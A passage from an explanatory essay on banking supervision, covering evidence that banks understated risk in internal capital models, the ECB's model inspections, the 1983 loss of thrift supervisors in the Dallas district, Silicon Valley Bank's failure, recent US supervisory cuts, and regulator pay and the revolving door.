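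They also doubt that more supervisors would solve the problem. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A model calibrated on old loans may predict well until capital requirements depend on its output. Banks then change which loans they make and which facts they record. On this view, even a supervisor's own model would deteriorate. The argument is plausible, but the study does not test it, since it covers one country and does not compare stronger supervision with weaker.

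### Banks in 21 countries

In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) compared countries using data on 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. All of the banks eventually received approval to use internal models. The study measured each bank's risk density, or risk-weighted assets divided by total assets.

After approval, density fell by 0.029 from an average of 0.515. For the average bank in the sample, this would raise the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital. The Committee had meant the models to reduce some requirements, so the fall was not suspicious in itself. Mariathasan and Merrouche therefore tested four possible reasons for it.

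The fall might have occurred because the banks moved their money into safer assets. Consistent with this, the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for company loans, home loans and liquid assets. But few banks reported these categories, so the sample shrank from as many as 597 yearly observations to 148. The effect returned when the researchers stopped controlling for the year, and it also persisted among banks with little capital. This makes it less likely that safer assets explain the whole fall, but dropping the control for the year is a weak remedy because the period included a financial crisis.

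Better measurement could also lower density, if the old weights had been too high for many loans. Banks could then hold less capital without becoming more fragile. To test this, Mariathasan and Merrouche looked at banks that later failed, were forced into a merger or needed a government rescue. Reported risk rose beforehand at the banks without approved models, as one would expect. It did not rise at the banks with approved models, and it fell at those that also had little capital. The models therefore either failed to detect the danger or were used to hide it. The test is weaker evidence about the banks that survived, whose models may well have improved on the old categories.

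Impaired loans, those on which a bank no longer expects full repayment, rose after approval at the well-capitalised banks but not at the weakly capitalised ones, which had cut their reported risk the most. This would count against the possibility that the models were just bad, as many financial models proved to be in 2008, because a bank that honestly underestimated risk would presumably make more bad loans as well. But the comparison works only if both kinds of bank classified bad loans in the same way. The researchers admit that a weak bank may delay calling a loan impaired, which makes its record look better than it is.

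The remaining explanation was manipulation. If banks were choosing convenient assumptions, closer scrutiny should have limited the fall in density. Density fell more in countries where the supervisor oversaw many banks with internal models, and less where external audit was stronger. The measure of audit strength counted answers to seven questions, including whether auditors had to report misconduct to supervisors and whether supervisors could take legal action against auditors. Mariathasan and Merrouche also name the number of supervisors per bank as a measure of scrutiny, but do not discuss a result for it.

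This is their most important test for regulator capacity, and it has two weaknesses. First, countries with many model-using banks differ from others in more than their supervisors' workload. Second, the test assumes that supervision does not affect honest errors, on the grounds that a supervisor is unlikely to know more about a bank's risks than the bank does. But a good examiner or auditor can surely find some mistakes that the bank's own staff missed, so stronger scrutiny could go with higher risk weights even if no bank manipulated anything. Whether scrutiny reduces manipulation or honest errors makes little practical difference to a regulator, since outside checks seem to make the reported figures more cautious in both cases.

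The researchers do not claim to have ruled out any of the four explanations, but they favour manipulation because it is the only one that fits all their results. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) published the paper under the same title in the *Journal of Financial Intermediation* and again concluded that strategic modelling accounts for part of the decline.

The German and international studies disagree about whether banks underestimate risk more under the advanced approach, which leaves more of the estimates to them, and neither study can settle the question. In Germany, loans under the advanced approach tended to have lower risk weights than those under the foundation approach, yet higher losses and higher interest rates. Behn and colleagues take this as evidence that more discretion makes the problem worse. The pattern would also be evidence against the idea that rigid rules cause the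 low estimates. But these are simple averages, and the differences tend to lose statistical significance once the comparison controls for each bank and firm. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no additional fall in density at banks with approval for the advanced approach, although those banks typically used it for only a small part of their assets.

Behn and colleagues cite three papers that confirm their findings in different settings: Plosser and Santos's *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng's *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017) and Berg and Koziol's *An Analysis of the Consistency of Banks' Internal Ratings* (2017). Mariathasan and Merrouche describe a more direct check by Britain's Financial Services Authority, which asked several banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolio with their own models. The resulting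 capital requirements varied widely. A supervisor cannot tell from such an exercise whether the differences reflect honest disagreement or manipulation, but can see which banks to question.

### Two hundred inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, tried to correct the banks' models by inspecting them. It and national supervisors began the review in 2016. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. Behn and colleagues put the number of staff involved at around 100.

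Even so, the banks had too many loan-loss models for the ECB to inspect them all. Its inspectors chose the ones that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst, and reached about two-thirds of the relevant lending by value. They examined nearly all the models for losses in financial markets.

Much of the preparation was meant to make the inspections more consistent. Specialists from different countries wrote a common guide to what the rules required, along with standard data requests and tests. When a team finished its report, experts who had seen the results from other banks checked that similar faults had led to similar findings. Supervisors who assess one bank at a time usually cannot make this kind of comparison.

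The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies and rated about 30% of them as severe. In the investigations of loans to households and small businesses, they found at least one severe problem with the estimates of default probability in 67% of cases, and with the estimates of how much a bank would lose after a default in 95%. The ECB does not attribute all of the deficiencies to banks gaming the rules, because national supervisors had interpreted some requirements differently in the past and other requirements had lacked clear guidance.

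The ECB nevertheless concluded that banks could keep using internal models, provided they corrected the faults. It was issuing 253 formal decisions, 74% of which restricted or modified the use of a model, for example by barring it for certain loans or changing its estimates. The ECB expected risk-weighted assets under the models it had reviewed to rise by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, that corresponds to €22 billion of capital. The ECB (2021) said the review had lowered banks' ratios of core capital to risk-weighted assets by an average of about 0.7 percentage points between 2018 and 2021.

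The increase includes the effect of model changes that the ECB approved during the review, so it does not measure manipulation. Of the 200 investigations, 81 also assessed changes that the banks themselves had asked for. The inspectors had selected many loan models because they looked weak, so the result may not apply to the other loan models.

The review is still evidence that extra supervisors can help. With enough inspectors, common methods and the power to impose restrictions, the ECB found errors that earlier supervision had left in place and made banks change their figures. The review took more than four years, and it began about nine years after the first German banks started using the models to calculate their capital requirements. The ECB's figures cannot show whether the improvement will last, but researchers could find out by repeating the German comparison of predictions and defaults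 on loans made after the review.

The inspectors' demands depended on how specific the rules were. Where a rule was specific, for instance about how to calculate a default rate, the ECB tended to order the bank to change its calculation. Where banks could design their own methods, it more often told them to document and justify what they had done, which a bank can do without changing the resulting figure.

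### Limits that do not depend on the model

Regulators can also reduce what a bank gains by understating its risk. A leverage ratio requires a minimum amount of capital for each euro of assets, however safe the bank says they are. Jürg Blum argued for one in *Why Basel II May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction* (2008). As Mariathasan and Merrouche describe his model, a bank with little capital has a stronger reason to under-report risk, because its owners keep the profits if things go well but can lose no more than their stake if they go badly. Such a bank is also harder to punish, since it has little for the supervisor to take.

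A leverage ratio helps on both counts, as this example shows. The numbers are simplified and are not Blum's own. A bank has a €100 million loan that should have a risk weight of 100%, but reports 30%. Each €1 million of capital costs the bank's owners €100,000 a year more than borrowing would. The bank holds exactly the required capital, and a supervisor who discovers the false weight can take all of it as a penalty. The bank under-reports unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain.

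| | No leverage ratio | Leverage ratio of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital if the bank reports honestly | €8m | €8m |
| Capital if it reports a weight of 30% | €2.4m | €5m |
| Yearly gain from under-reporting | €0.56m | €0.30m |
| Largest possible penalty | €2.4m | €5m |
| Detection probability needed to deter | 23% | 6% |

The leverage ratio nearly halves the gain and more than doubles the possible penalty, so a supervisor that catches only one false report in ten could still deter this bank. Economists disagree about how much capital costs a bank compared with borrowing. Mariathasan and Merrouche assume that banks find capital costly, because banks lobby for lower requirements. If capital cost no more than borrowing, the bank in the example would have no reason to cheat.

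However, a bank with a truly safe loan must also hold €5 million, although the loan's risk would require only €2.4 million. Every loan with a risk weight below 62.5% now needs the same capital, which brings back some of the distortion that Basel II was meant to remove. Banks can also manipulate a leverage ratio by overstating the value of their assets, which makes them appear to have more capital than they do.

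The evidence supports using both the risk-weighted ratio and the simple leverage ratio. In a 2012 draft of their paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche compared how well each had predicted bank failures between 2007 and 2010. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failures better when a crisis was unlikely, and the leverage ratio did better when one was likely. A supervisor with only the risk-weighted ratio would therefore have had the weaker predictor when a crisis was likely and accurate predictions mattered most.

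Basel III, which the Committee released in 2010 after the financial crisis, kept internal models and added a leverage ratio. In December 2017 the Committee agreed to end the use of models for some purposes, including estimates of how much a bank would lose on certain loans that rarely default. ECB inspectors later found that some banks had based their estimates on unrepresentative data because they had so few past defaults to learn from, which gave the decision some support.

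The 2017 agreement also raised the minimum default probability that a bank may enter into the formula. This addresses the loans that look safest, where the German errors were largest, but a low minimum corrects only part of such an error. In the German group rated safest, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. A minimum of 0.1%, for example, would still have been less than a fifth of the actual rate.

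The broadest new limit, the output floor, restricts how far a bank's total requirement can fall below what the standard approach would require. For a bank whose only asset is the €100 million company loan from the earlier example, the standard approach requires €8 million. With a 70% floor, the bank must hold at least €5.6 million, even if its model gives €4.8 million. As with the floor for the ammonia plant, the supervisor still has to understand the model whenever it gives a figure above the minimum.

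These limits bind banks only once national authorities write them into their own rules. In 2021, more than three years after the Committee's agreement, Behn and colleagues noted that major jurisdictions had yet to implement the changes and that bank lobby groups were strongly opposing them.

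## What changes when there are more or fewer bank examiners

The ECB's review combined extra inspectors with common methods and binding decisions, so we can't isolate the effect of the number of supervisors. An unplanned test in the United States came closer in 1983, when a regulator moved one of its offices and lost most of the supervisors who worked there.

### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

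The office belonged to the Federal Home Loan Bank system, which oversaw savings and loan associations, or thrifts. These lenders took deposits and mostly financed home mortgages. The system had twelve regional banks, each with its own supervisors. The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and had its headquarters in Little Rock. Texans had campaigned since the 1950s to move the headquarters to Dallas, and they succeeded once Arkansas's delegation in Congress had lost influence. The headquarters moved in September 1983, only a few months after the federal board in Washington approved the change.

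Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018) treats what followed as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. Of the 48 employees in the district's supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) traces that count to Washington Post articles. Almost all of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. The only two remaining field agents split the district along the Red River and together had to watch almost 500 thrifts, about 170 with federal charters. Later in the savings and loan crisis, the normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor.

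The system divided oversight between examiners and supervisors. Examiners worked for the board in Washington. They checked the accounts for technical compliance and had no authority to question the value of a loan. Supervisors worked for the regional bank. They judged the quality of a thrift's loans and managers, and pressed its directors to correct problems. The move removed nearly all the supervisors at once. The district lost fewer examiners, but examinations per thrift still fell by 28% over the following year, and many that would have taken several days now took less than one. In fiscal year 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22% across the system. Both k and d in the detection formula fell.

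The rules stayed the same, and Kandrac and Schlusche concentrated on federally chartered thrifts because those in the ninth district had the same capital requirements and investment limits as those elsewhere. The decision to move had little to do with the thrifts' condition. A government survey beforehand found that the thrifts did not clearly favour or oppose the move, and that its only major advantage was easier travel.

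### Riskier loans and faster growth

Congress had recently let thrifts expand into commercial property and construction loans, which few of their managers knew well. Kandrac and Schlusche added these loans to thrifts' investments in certain subsidiaries and measured the total as a share of assets. They then compared the change in the ninth district with the change elsewhere:

effect = change in the ninth district − change in other districts.

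In an invented example, if the risky share rose from 10% to 16% in the district and from 7% to 8% elsewhere, the effect would be 6 minus 1, or 5 percentage points. Comparing the two changes removes any existing difference between the district and the rest of the country, as well as any nationwide trend.

The actual effect on the risky share averaged about 5 percentage points over the period to mid-1985 in the simplest comparison, and about 3.5 after controls for local economic conditions and the thrifts' own finances. By the end of 1985 the gap had passed 7 points. This was a large change for the district's thrifts, which had started with a risky share of just under 10%. They also had little capital to absorb losses. Thrifts' net worth averaged about 3.5% of assets by the mid-1980s, and less than 1% on a stricter measure.

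The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% more than the others over roughly two years. Their reported capital ratios rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to thrifts elsewhere, but only because they counted items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which offer little protection in a failure. Without those items, the ratio fell by about one percentage point, so the reported figures made the thrifts look stronger than they were, as the banks' own risk models had done for the banks.

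Oil could also explain the difference, since Texas and Louisiana depended on it and had gone through a property boom. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this by comparing Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which had equally little oil but a different thrift supervisor. Arkansas thrifts still increased their share of risky assets by about 5 percentage points more than Missouri thrifts did. Texan thrifts did not behave differently from others in the district. The results were also similar when the researchers compared the district only with the one run from Atlanta, or matched each of its thrifts with a similar one elsewhere.

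The district's thrifts do not appear to have been gambling to recover from a hidden loss. If they had been, the weakest should have taken the most extra risk, but thrifts with more and less capital responded alike. Similar commercial banks in the same places, which had other supervisors, also showed no significant increase in risky lending. An unknown shock that hit only thrifts in those five states could still have produced the pattern. The evidence from commercial banks makes that unlikely, but nobody can rule it out from a single event.

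The experiment is also of limited use for setting budgets. Supervision almost disappeared just as firms were entering an unfamiliar business, so the results can't show how much risk a 10% cut would add at a well-staffed agency. Nor can they separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of losing skill, because the district lost its most experienced people and replaced them partly with trainees.

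### More failures, at a higher cost

To estimate how many thrifts failed because of the move, Kandrac and Schlusche measured how risky assets and weak capital affected failures in the other districts. They then applied those relationships to the extra risk in the ninth district. They estimated that this extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30%, which increased the probability by about 5 percentage points from a base of 26%. They attribute roughly 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost to the federal insurance fund of about $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars.

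They call this calculation naive, and it is best treated as a rough guide. Five per cent of the 170 federal thrifts would be only eight or nine failures. The figure of 24 is about five per cent of the whole group of almost 500, so they seem to have assumed that the state-chartered thrifts reacted in the same way.

The evidence on the cost of each failure is more direct. In an earlier draft under the same title, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) found that thrift failures from 1983 to 1990 cost the insurance fund 81% of the failed thrifts' assets in the Dallas district and 36% in the next-highest district. For failed commercial banks, the cost in the Dallas district was 16% of assets, which ranked seventh among the twelve districts. When they controlled for the thrifts' condition and the local economy, the cost of a thrift failure as a share of assets was still about 30 percentage points higher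 in the Dallas district than elsewhere.

Part of the extra cost came from worse loans, which left the insurance fund with more assets that no buyer would take. The rest came from delay, because an insolvent lender that stays open can keep adding to its losses. Among thrifts that failed, the odds of already being below the minimum net worth of 3% a year earlier were about three times as high in the ninth district as elsewhere.

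According to Tarullo, Edward Kane, an economist who studied the crisis, argued instead that supervisors were unwilling to close thrifts promptly because each closure would count against their own reputations. But supervisors in every district had the same incentive, so it does not explain why thrifts in this one stayed open longer. A regulator may also lack the money to close a firm it knows should close. Kandrac and Schlusche cite work by James Barth and colleagues, who found that the authorities were less likely to close a thrift when the insurance fund was short of cash.

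### When 250 outsiders arrived

Rebuilding the staff took more than two years. New supervisors needed training, and the district needed an exemption to recruit more examiners because the White House budget office had ordered staff reductions at the end of 1983. At the beginning of 1986 the board's chairman asked the other eleven districts for help. Ten lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week campaign. San Francisco sent no one because Californian thrifts were in trouble too.

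Many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. Examinations more than tripled from their 1985 level and enforcement actions rose by 76%, although some of that increase must have come from backlog. Staff also sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

The gap in risky lending stopped widening when the outside examiners arrived, and it later narrowed. Their arrival seems to have been enough to curb new risk-taking, even though they knew nothing about these particular thrifts. The timing fits the idea that lenders respond to the chance of detection. But oil prices also collapsed in early 1986, which would have discouraged property lending in Texas and Louisiana whatever the examiners did. The examiners also came too late to prevent the loans already made, many of which went bad over the following years.

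Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) reached the same main conclusions in the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. Bank Director quotes their argument that if supervision mattered even at what many considered the most ineffectual supervisor in the country, modern supervisors should matter too. That is reasonable, but a modern bank is much harder to understand than a thrift that had begun to lend to shopping centres.

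### Hours, distance and strictness

Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu studied smaller changes in supervision in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2014). They compared almost identical banks on either side of a threshold in the American rules that determine how often a bank must be examined. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's summary, the banks examined more often had fewer loan losses and late payments.

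*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) uses records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time. Supervisors normally spend more time on banks with problems, which makes supervision look harmful. To avoid this bias, the researchers used a bank's size rank within its Federal Reserve district as a stand-in for attention that did not depend on its problems. The largest banks in each of the twelve districts receive extra hours. A bank with $20 billion in assets that is the second largest in its district therefore gets more attention than a bank of the same size that is the fifteenth largest in another, even though the two may be equally risky.

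Banks that examiners spent more hours on had fewer late-paying borrowers but set aside similar reserves against losses. Their profits and growth were no lower, which suggests that the extra hours did not simply make the banks do less business. In *Bank Supervision*, a survey of the research, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) conclude that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but that economists agree less about whether the reduction has drawbacks.

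An agency with a fixed staff can give one bank more hours only by taking them from another. Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend studied that choice in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2021), using a mathematical model fitted to the hours of Federal Reserve supervisors. They found large economies of scale, with big banks taking fewer hours per dollar of assets than small ones. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved hours towards the largest banks, which they estimate raised the average risk across all banks. The shift may still have been sensible, because the failure of a very large bank does far more damage. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, unlike a comparison of two similar banks.

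The distance between examiners and banks also matters. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time. Local supervisors can pick up information that never reaches a written report, such as which managers have stopped speaking to each other. They may also grow too close to the banks they watch, a danger Gopalan and colleagues mention. In this case, the harm from losing proximity seems to have outweighed any benefit from greater independence.

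The opposite trade-off appeared when the ECB took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks from national supervisors in 2014. *Supranational Supervision* (2022), by Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig, found that banks under the ECB had to hold more capital for loans to the same firm than banks that stayed with their national supervisor. But the ECB-supervised banks' risk estimates also became less informative. The ECB was stricter and treated banks more equally, but had less local knowledge.

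Strictness can also change while the number of examiners stays about the same. Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) and found that banks took corrective action when the stricter examiners' turn came. They found no link between the number of examiners and leniency. Kandrac and Schlusche acknowledge that this is in tension with their own result. Both findings can be true if the first few supervisors deter much more than those added to a working agency.

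*The Death of a Regulator* (João Granja and Christian Leuz, 2024) studies what happened when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the 2008 crisis and moved its thrifts to stricter supervisors. The office had taken over the Home Loan Bank system's role in 1989 and was known for its leniency. After the move, the thrifts lent more to small businesses, mainly if they already had enough capital. Granja and Leuz suggest that the stricter supervisors made managers improve how they assessed loans, in which case strict supervision does not always reduce credit.

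Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, find that American supervisors have predicted most bank failures with considerable accuracy. During the global financial crisis, stricter supervision led banks to admit more of their losses. Supervisors of many failing banks therefore seem to have less trouble finding the problem than getting the bank to acknowledge it.

The table shows what each study comes closest to isolating and what else may have changed.

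| Study | Closest to isolating | What else may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Staff numbers | Experience, since senior people left |
| Rezende and Wu | Frequency of examinations | Little, close to the threshold |
| Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser | Hours of attention | Seniority of the staff on the largest banks |
| Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend | Hours of attention | Whatever the model leaves out |
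| Gopalan and colleagues | Distance | Staff and local knowledge |
| Haselmann, Singla and Vig | A change of supervisor | Distance, strictness and independence together |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Strictness | Skill |
| Granja and Leuz | Strictness | Skill and procedures |
| Correia and colleagues | Strictness | Skill |

None of these studies isolates examiners' skill, although it counts as much as the number of reviews in the detection formula. Researchers can count examiners and measure the distance to an office far more easily than they can grade judgement. The best evidence on skill comes from official inquiries into failed banks, which are much more detailed than the studies but establish cause with much less certainty.

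### Silicon Valley Bank

The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had the power to demand any document. The bank, which served start-ups and technology companies, had quadrupled in size within a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had invested much of that money in long-dated government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. As rates rose quickly during 2022, it removed the hedges that would have protected it. It also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

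At the end of 2022 the bank reported equity of $15 billion. At market prices its equity would have been minus $3 billion. The rules for banks of its size allowed it to leave losses on its bonds out of its regulatory capital until it sold them, and its capital ratios stayed well above the minimum. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on a bond sale and tried to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

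The Federal Reserve reviewed its own conduct and, unusually, released many of its letters to the bank. Tarullo, a former member of its board, draws on that review and on a separate report by its inspector general. The supervisors had criticised how the bank managed its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals), but they paid much more attention to its procedures than to how much liquidity it had. In July 2022 the bank failed its own liquidity stress test, just as it became subject to a rule requiring it to hold enough liquid assets to pass. The supervisors appear to have accepted management's argument that the shortfall was merely "operational", and they took no action.

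They also knew that the bank had responded to unfavourable results from its models by changing the models' assumptions rather than its business. Again they did not respond quickly or firmly. But the released documents give no sign that they understood how dangerous the bonds had become. According to the inspector general, they were reassured because the bonds were very unlikely to default, which was true but irrelevant.

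The supervisors missed the danger in the bonds mainly because they lacked expertise. The inspector general found that the team that supervised the bank while it was still a smaller regional institution didn't have the skills for a firm growing so fast. Analysts outside the bank knew about the bond losses, so the information was available. Twice as many examiners with the same gap in expertise would probably have missed the problem too. At Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, the supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), was also short of examiners. It said it had struggled to fill the team and that the people it did have lacked the right experience.

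Any supervisor could see what was wrong with the changed model assumptions, and these supervisors did. They lacked the will to act, or a procedure that let them act in time. Tarullo takes the inspector general's report as a sign that senior officials had made formal enforcement harder to start. A former senior supervisor told him that "everything" had gone wrong. It is unclear from the reports how much of the delay came from patient supervisors in California and how much from slow or demanding reviews above them.

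Tarullo thinks even leaders who want rigorous supervision can make such failures more likely by drawing up lists of priorities, which their staff learn to work through. A supervisor who completes the list is safe even if the bank later fails for some other reason. One who spends a month on an unlisted risk may neglect a listed one, or may ask for enforcement and be refused, which gives the bank less reason to listen. Over the years, supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank's failure seems remote, while the consequences of ignoring the leadership's priorities are immediate. He admits that this is not scientific evidence. If he is right, though, new staff would help only if they had time and permission to look beyond the list, because leaders could easily fill their time by adding more priorities.

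Political pressure can make an agency less willing to act even when its analysis is correct. In January 2006, American bank regulators proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending. At a hearing that September, members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would harm economic growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many of them after heavy losses on commercial property. Outsiders tend to hear more about supervision that is too strict than too lax, because banks complain about strictness, while lax supervision has no comparable group of victims until a bank fails.

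Inquiries into bank failures are also biased, because they examine only the banks that failed and do so with hindsight. Correia and colleagues find that supervisors foresee most failures, so the Silicon Valley Bank case may show how supervisors miss unusual risks at a fast-growing firm more than how they usually perform.

### Fewer supervisors and narrower supervision since 2025

The Federal Reserve System had 2,448 supervisory staff in 2001 and about 3,700 in 2022. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 27% more examiners in 2024 than in 1999. Over the same 25 years, the combined assets of the five largest banking groups rose from about $2.3 trillion to $13.2 trillion, more than tripling after inflation. One $10 billion bank takes less time to examine than five $2 billion banks, so the number of supervisors did not need to grow as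 fast as assets. Tarullo still concludes that their relative capacity fell. The largest groups had also moved into derivatives and securities trading, which are harder to judge than ordinary loans.

The current number of supervisors is uncertain because the three federal agencies do not report headcounts regularly or in a common form. Besides the 30% cut planned at the Federal Reserve, Tarullo cites a July 2025 press report of job cuts at the OCC, just as a new law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, was adding to its work.

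The agencies have also changed what the remaining staff may do. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to concentrate on practices likely to cause material financial harm, and the Federal Reserve adopted a similar policy. Its leaders want examiners to spend less time on processes and documents. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank supports their view, because its supervisors studied procedures while the bank's position deteriorated. But those processes include checking the models that banks use to calculate their capital. Under a rating system that the Federal Reserve revised in November 2025, a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient". Silicon Valley Bank would have met the capital condition, since its reported capital was more than satisfactory until the week it failed.

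Since April 2026, Federal Reserve supervisors have also needed specific approval for a horizontal review, which examines the same practice or type of asset at several banks. Tarullo accepts that some limits on these reviews were justified if supervisors used them to impose one preferred procedure on every bank. But with fewer of them, even a large staff may miss a bias like the one in the German risk models.

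The leaders of the banking agencies may also become less independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the reasoning to extend to the OCC and the FDIC, though perhaps not to the Federal Reserve. Officials who can lose their jobs at any time will find it harder to restrain lending during a boom.

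In March 2026 the three agencies proposed new capital rules that would make up for some of the lost scrutiny. One of them would change the provision that let Silicon Valley Bank leave its bond losses out of its capital. Such losses would then reduce a bank's reported capital ratio without an examiner having to look for them.

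## Pay, hiring and regulatory capture

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors lacked people who understood a fast-growing bank with a large bond portfolio, and banks pay the most for such people. An agency that wants expertise has to compete for it with the firms it oversees and often has to hire from them, which may make the agency more skilled but less independent.

### Why skilled people go to the banks

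The usual explanation is that governments pay badly. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, show that a skill gap can arise even if agencies have plenty of money. Their theoretical model rests on four main assumptions:

- Some workers are more skilled than others, and skill is equally useful in both jobs. A skilled banker's projects succeed more often, and a skilled regulator more often finds out whether a banker has misbehaved.
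- Banks compete for staff, so bankers earn what they are expected to produce.
- People value something about regulatory work besides the pay, such as a sense of public service. This benefit is worth the same to everyone, and it exceeds what they could expect to gain from misconduct as a banker.
- Agencies have a fixed budget and try to establish the truth about as many bankers as they can.

In Bond and Glode's example, a skilled worker succeeds two times in three and a less skilled one once in three. A successful project earns the bank 300, which can be read as $300,000, so banks pay the skilled worker $200,000 on average and the less skilled one $100,000. If the appeal of regulatory work is worth $50,000 after subtracting the expected gains from misconduct, an agency can hire them for $150,000 and $50,000. The skilled worker then costs the agency three times as much but succeeds only twice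 as often. The agency therefore hires less skilled people first, and turns to skilled ones only if it runs out of less skilled candidates before it runs out of money.

The table adds an agency budget of $1.5 million and a boom that doubles the profit from a successful project.

| | Ordinary times | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Agency pay needed for a skilled worker | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Agency pay needed for a less skilled worker | $50,000 | $150,000 |
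| Bankers correctly assessed if the agency hires only skilled staff | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Bankers correctly assessed if it hires only less skilled staff | 10 | 3.3 |

During the boom, an agency achieves a third as much with the same budget. If it employs both skilled and less skilled staff, it loses the skilled ones first, because the boom raises the pay they could get at a bank by $200,000, compared with $100,000 for their colleagues. Detection then falls because fewer and less skilled regulators are watching more bankers. Weak enforcement also makes misconduct more profitable and banking more attractive, which raises the salaries the agency has to match. Two countries with similar budgets could therefore end up with very different levels of misconduct.

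A larger budget would let the agency check more bankers, but its staff would still be less skilled on average than the bankers. Bond and Glode consider this efficient for a given budget, because cheaper staff find more misconduct per dollar. Their conclusion requires that two mediocre examiners can do the work of one good one, and they acknowledge that their results depend on some such substitution. This assumption is reasonable for checking whether a bank has filed its reports, but much less so for reviewing its risk model, because an unskilled examiner might never recognise that the model is biased. An agency that enforces technical standards may therefore have to hire skilled examiners even when they look expensive.

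The model also suggests that outsourcing checks to private firms can be a mistake. If the firms' staff are less motivated by public service, they will want higher pay for the same work.

In a version of the model with two career stages, young regulators learn on the job, and those who become highly skilled move to a bank. The prospect of that move helps attract recruits, so they accept lower starting pay. Banning such moves would make young regulators more expensive to hire.

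Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, partially test the model. They used the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators to trace their job moves from 1988 to 2013. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the number of regulators fell when the economy was strong and rose when it was weak, mainly because more people left for the private sector in good times. The median stay was six years, but regulators with a postgraduate or law degree stayed about two years less than the others. About 88% of the people who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

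The model implies that the most skilled staff should leave first in good times, but the rise in departures was no stronger among the better educated. Degrees are a poor measure of skill, though, and an examiner without one may be the best in the office at judging a loan portfolio.

### Leniency or expertise

There are two main accounts of how the prospect of a bank job affects a regulator's current staff. In the "quid pro quo" account, they go easy on banks that might hire them. In the rival account, they build up expertise and a reputation for skill because banks will pay for both. That gives them a reason to be strict, but also to favour complicated rules, because their knowledge is worth more when the rules are hard to understand.

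Lucca and colleagues derived different predictions from the two accounts. If banks reward leniency, fewer officials should leave for the private sector when enforcement is heavy. If banks reward expertise, more people should join the regulators at such times to learn the rules, and more should leave to sell what they have learned. They counted the most severe formal orders each federal agency issued in each state and year, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice and restrictions on banks that were short of capital.

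Moves into and out of regulation both rose with enforcement. About seven more orders in a state and year were associated with an increase of roughly 1.7 percentage points in the chance that someone in the sample moved into regulation, and of 0.3 points in the chance that someone left. The increase in departures is small, but the quid pro quo account predicts a decrease. This increase also remained in comparisons between states in the same year, so national booms and recessions do not explain it.

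Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve", with good reason. A bank under a severe order needs employees who know how to satisfy an examiner, so it might recruit from the agency whether or not officials there had been lenient. State totals also don't show whether an individual official softened a report before receiving a job offer. They mention a somewhat closer test in *Inconsistent Regulators*, the study of banks that alternate between state and federal examiners. It found that state regulators that gave harsher ratings lost more staff to the private sector.

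In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied firms that hired former officials. They found that in the quarter after the hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and its risk-management activity increased. The effect was strongest for hires from agencies that directly monitor financial firms' risk. Former officials also earned more than comparable executives. On the day a hire was announced, the firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry, or 0.8% for board members and the top three executives.

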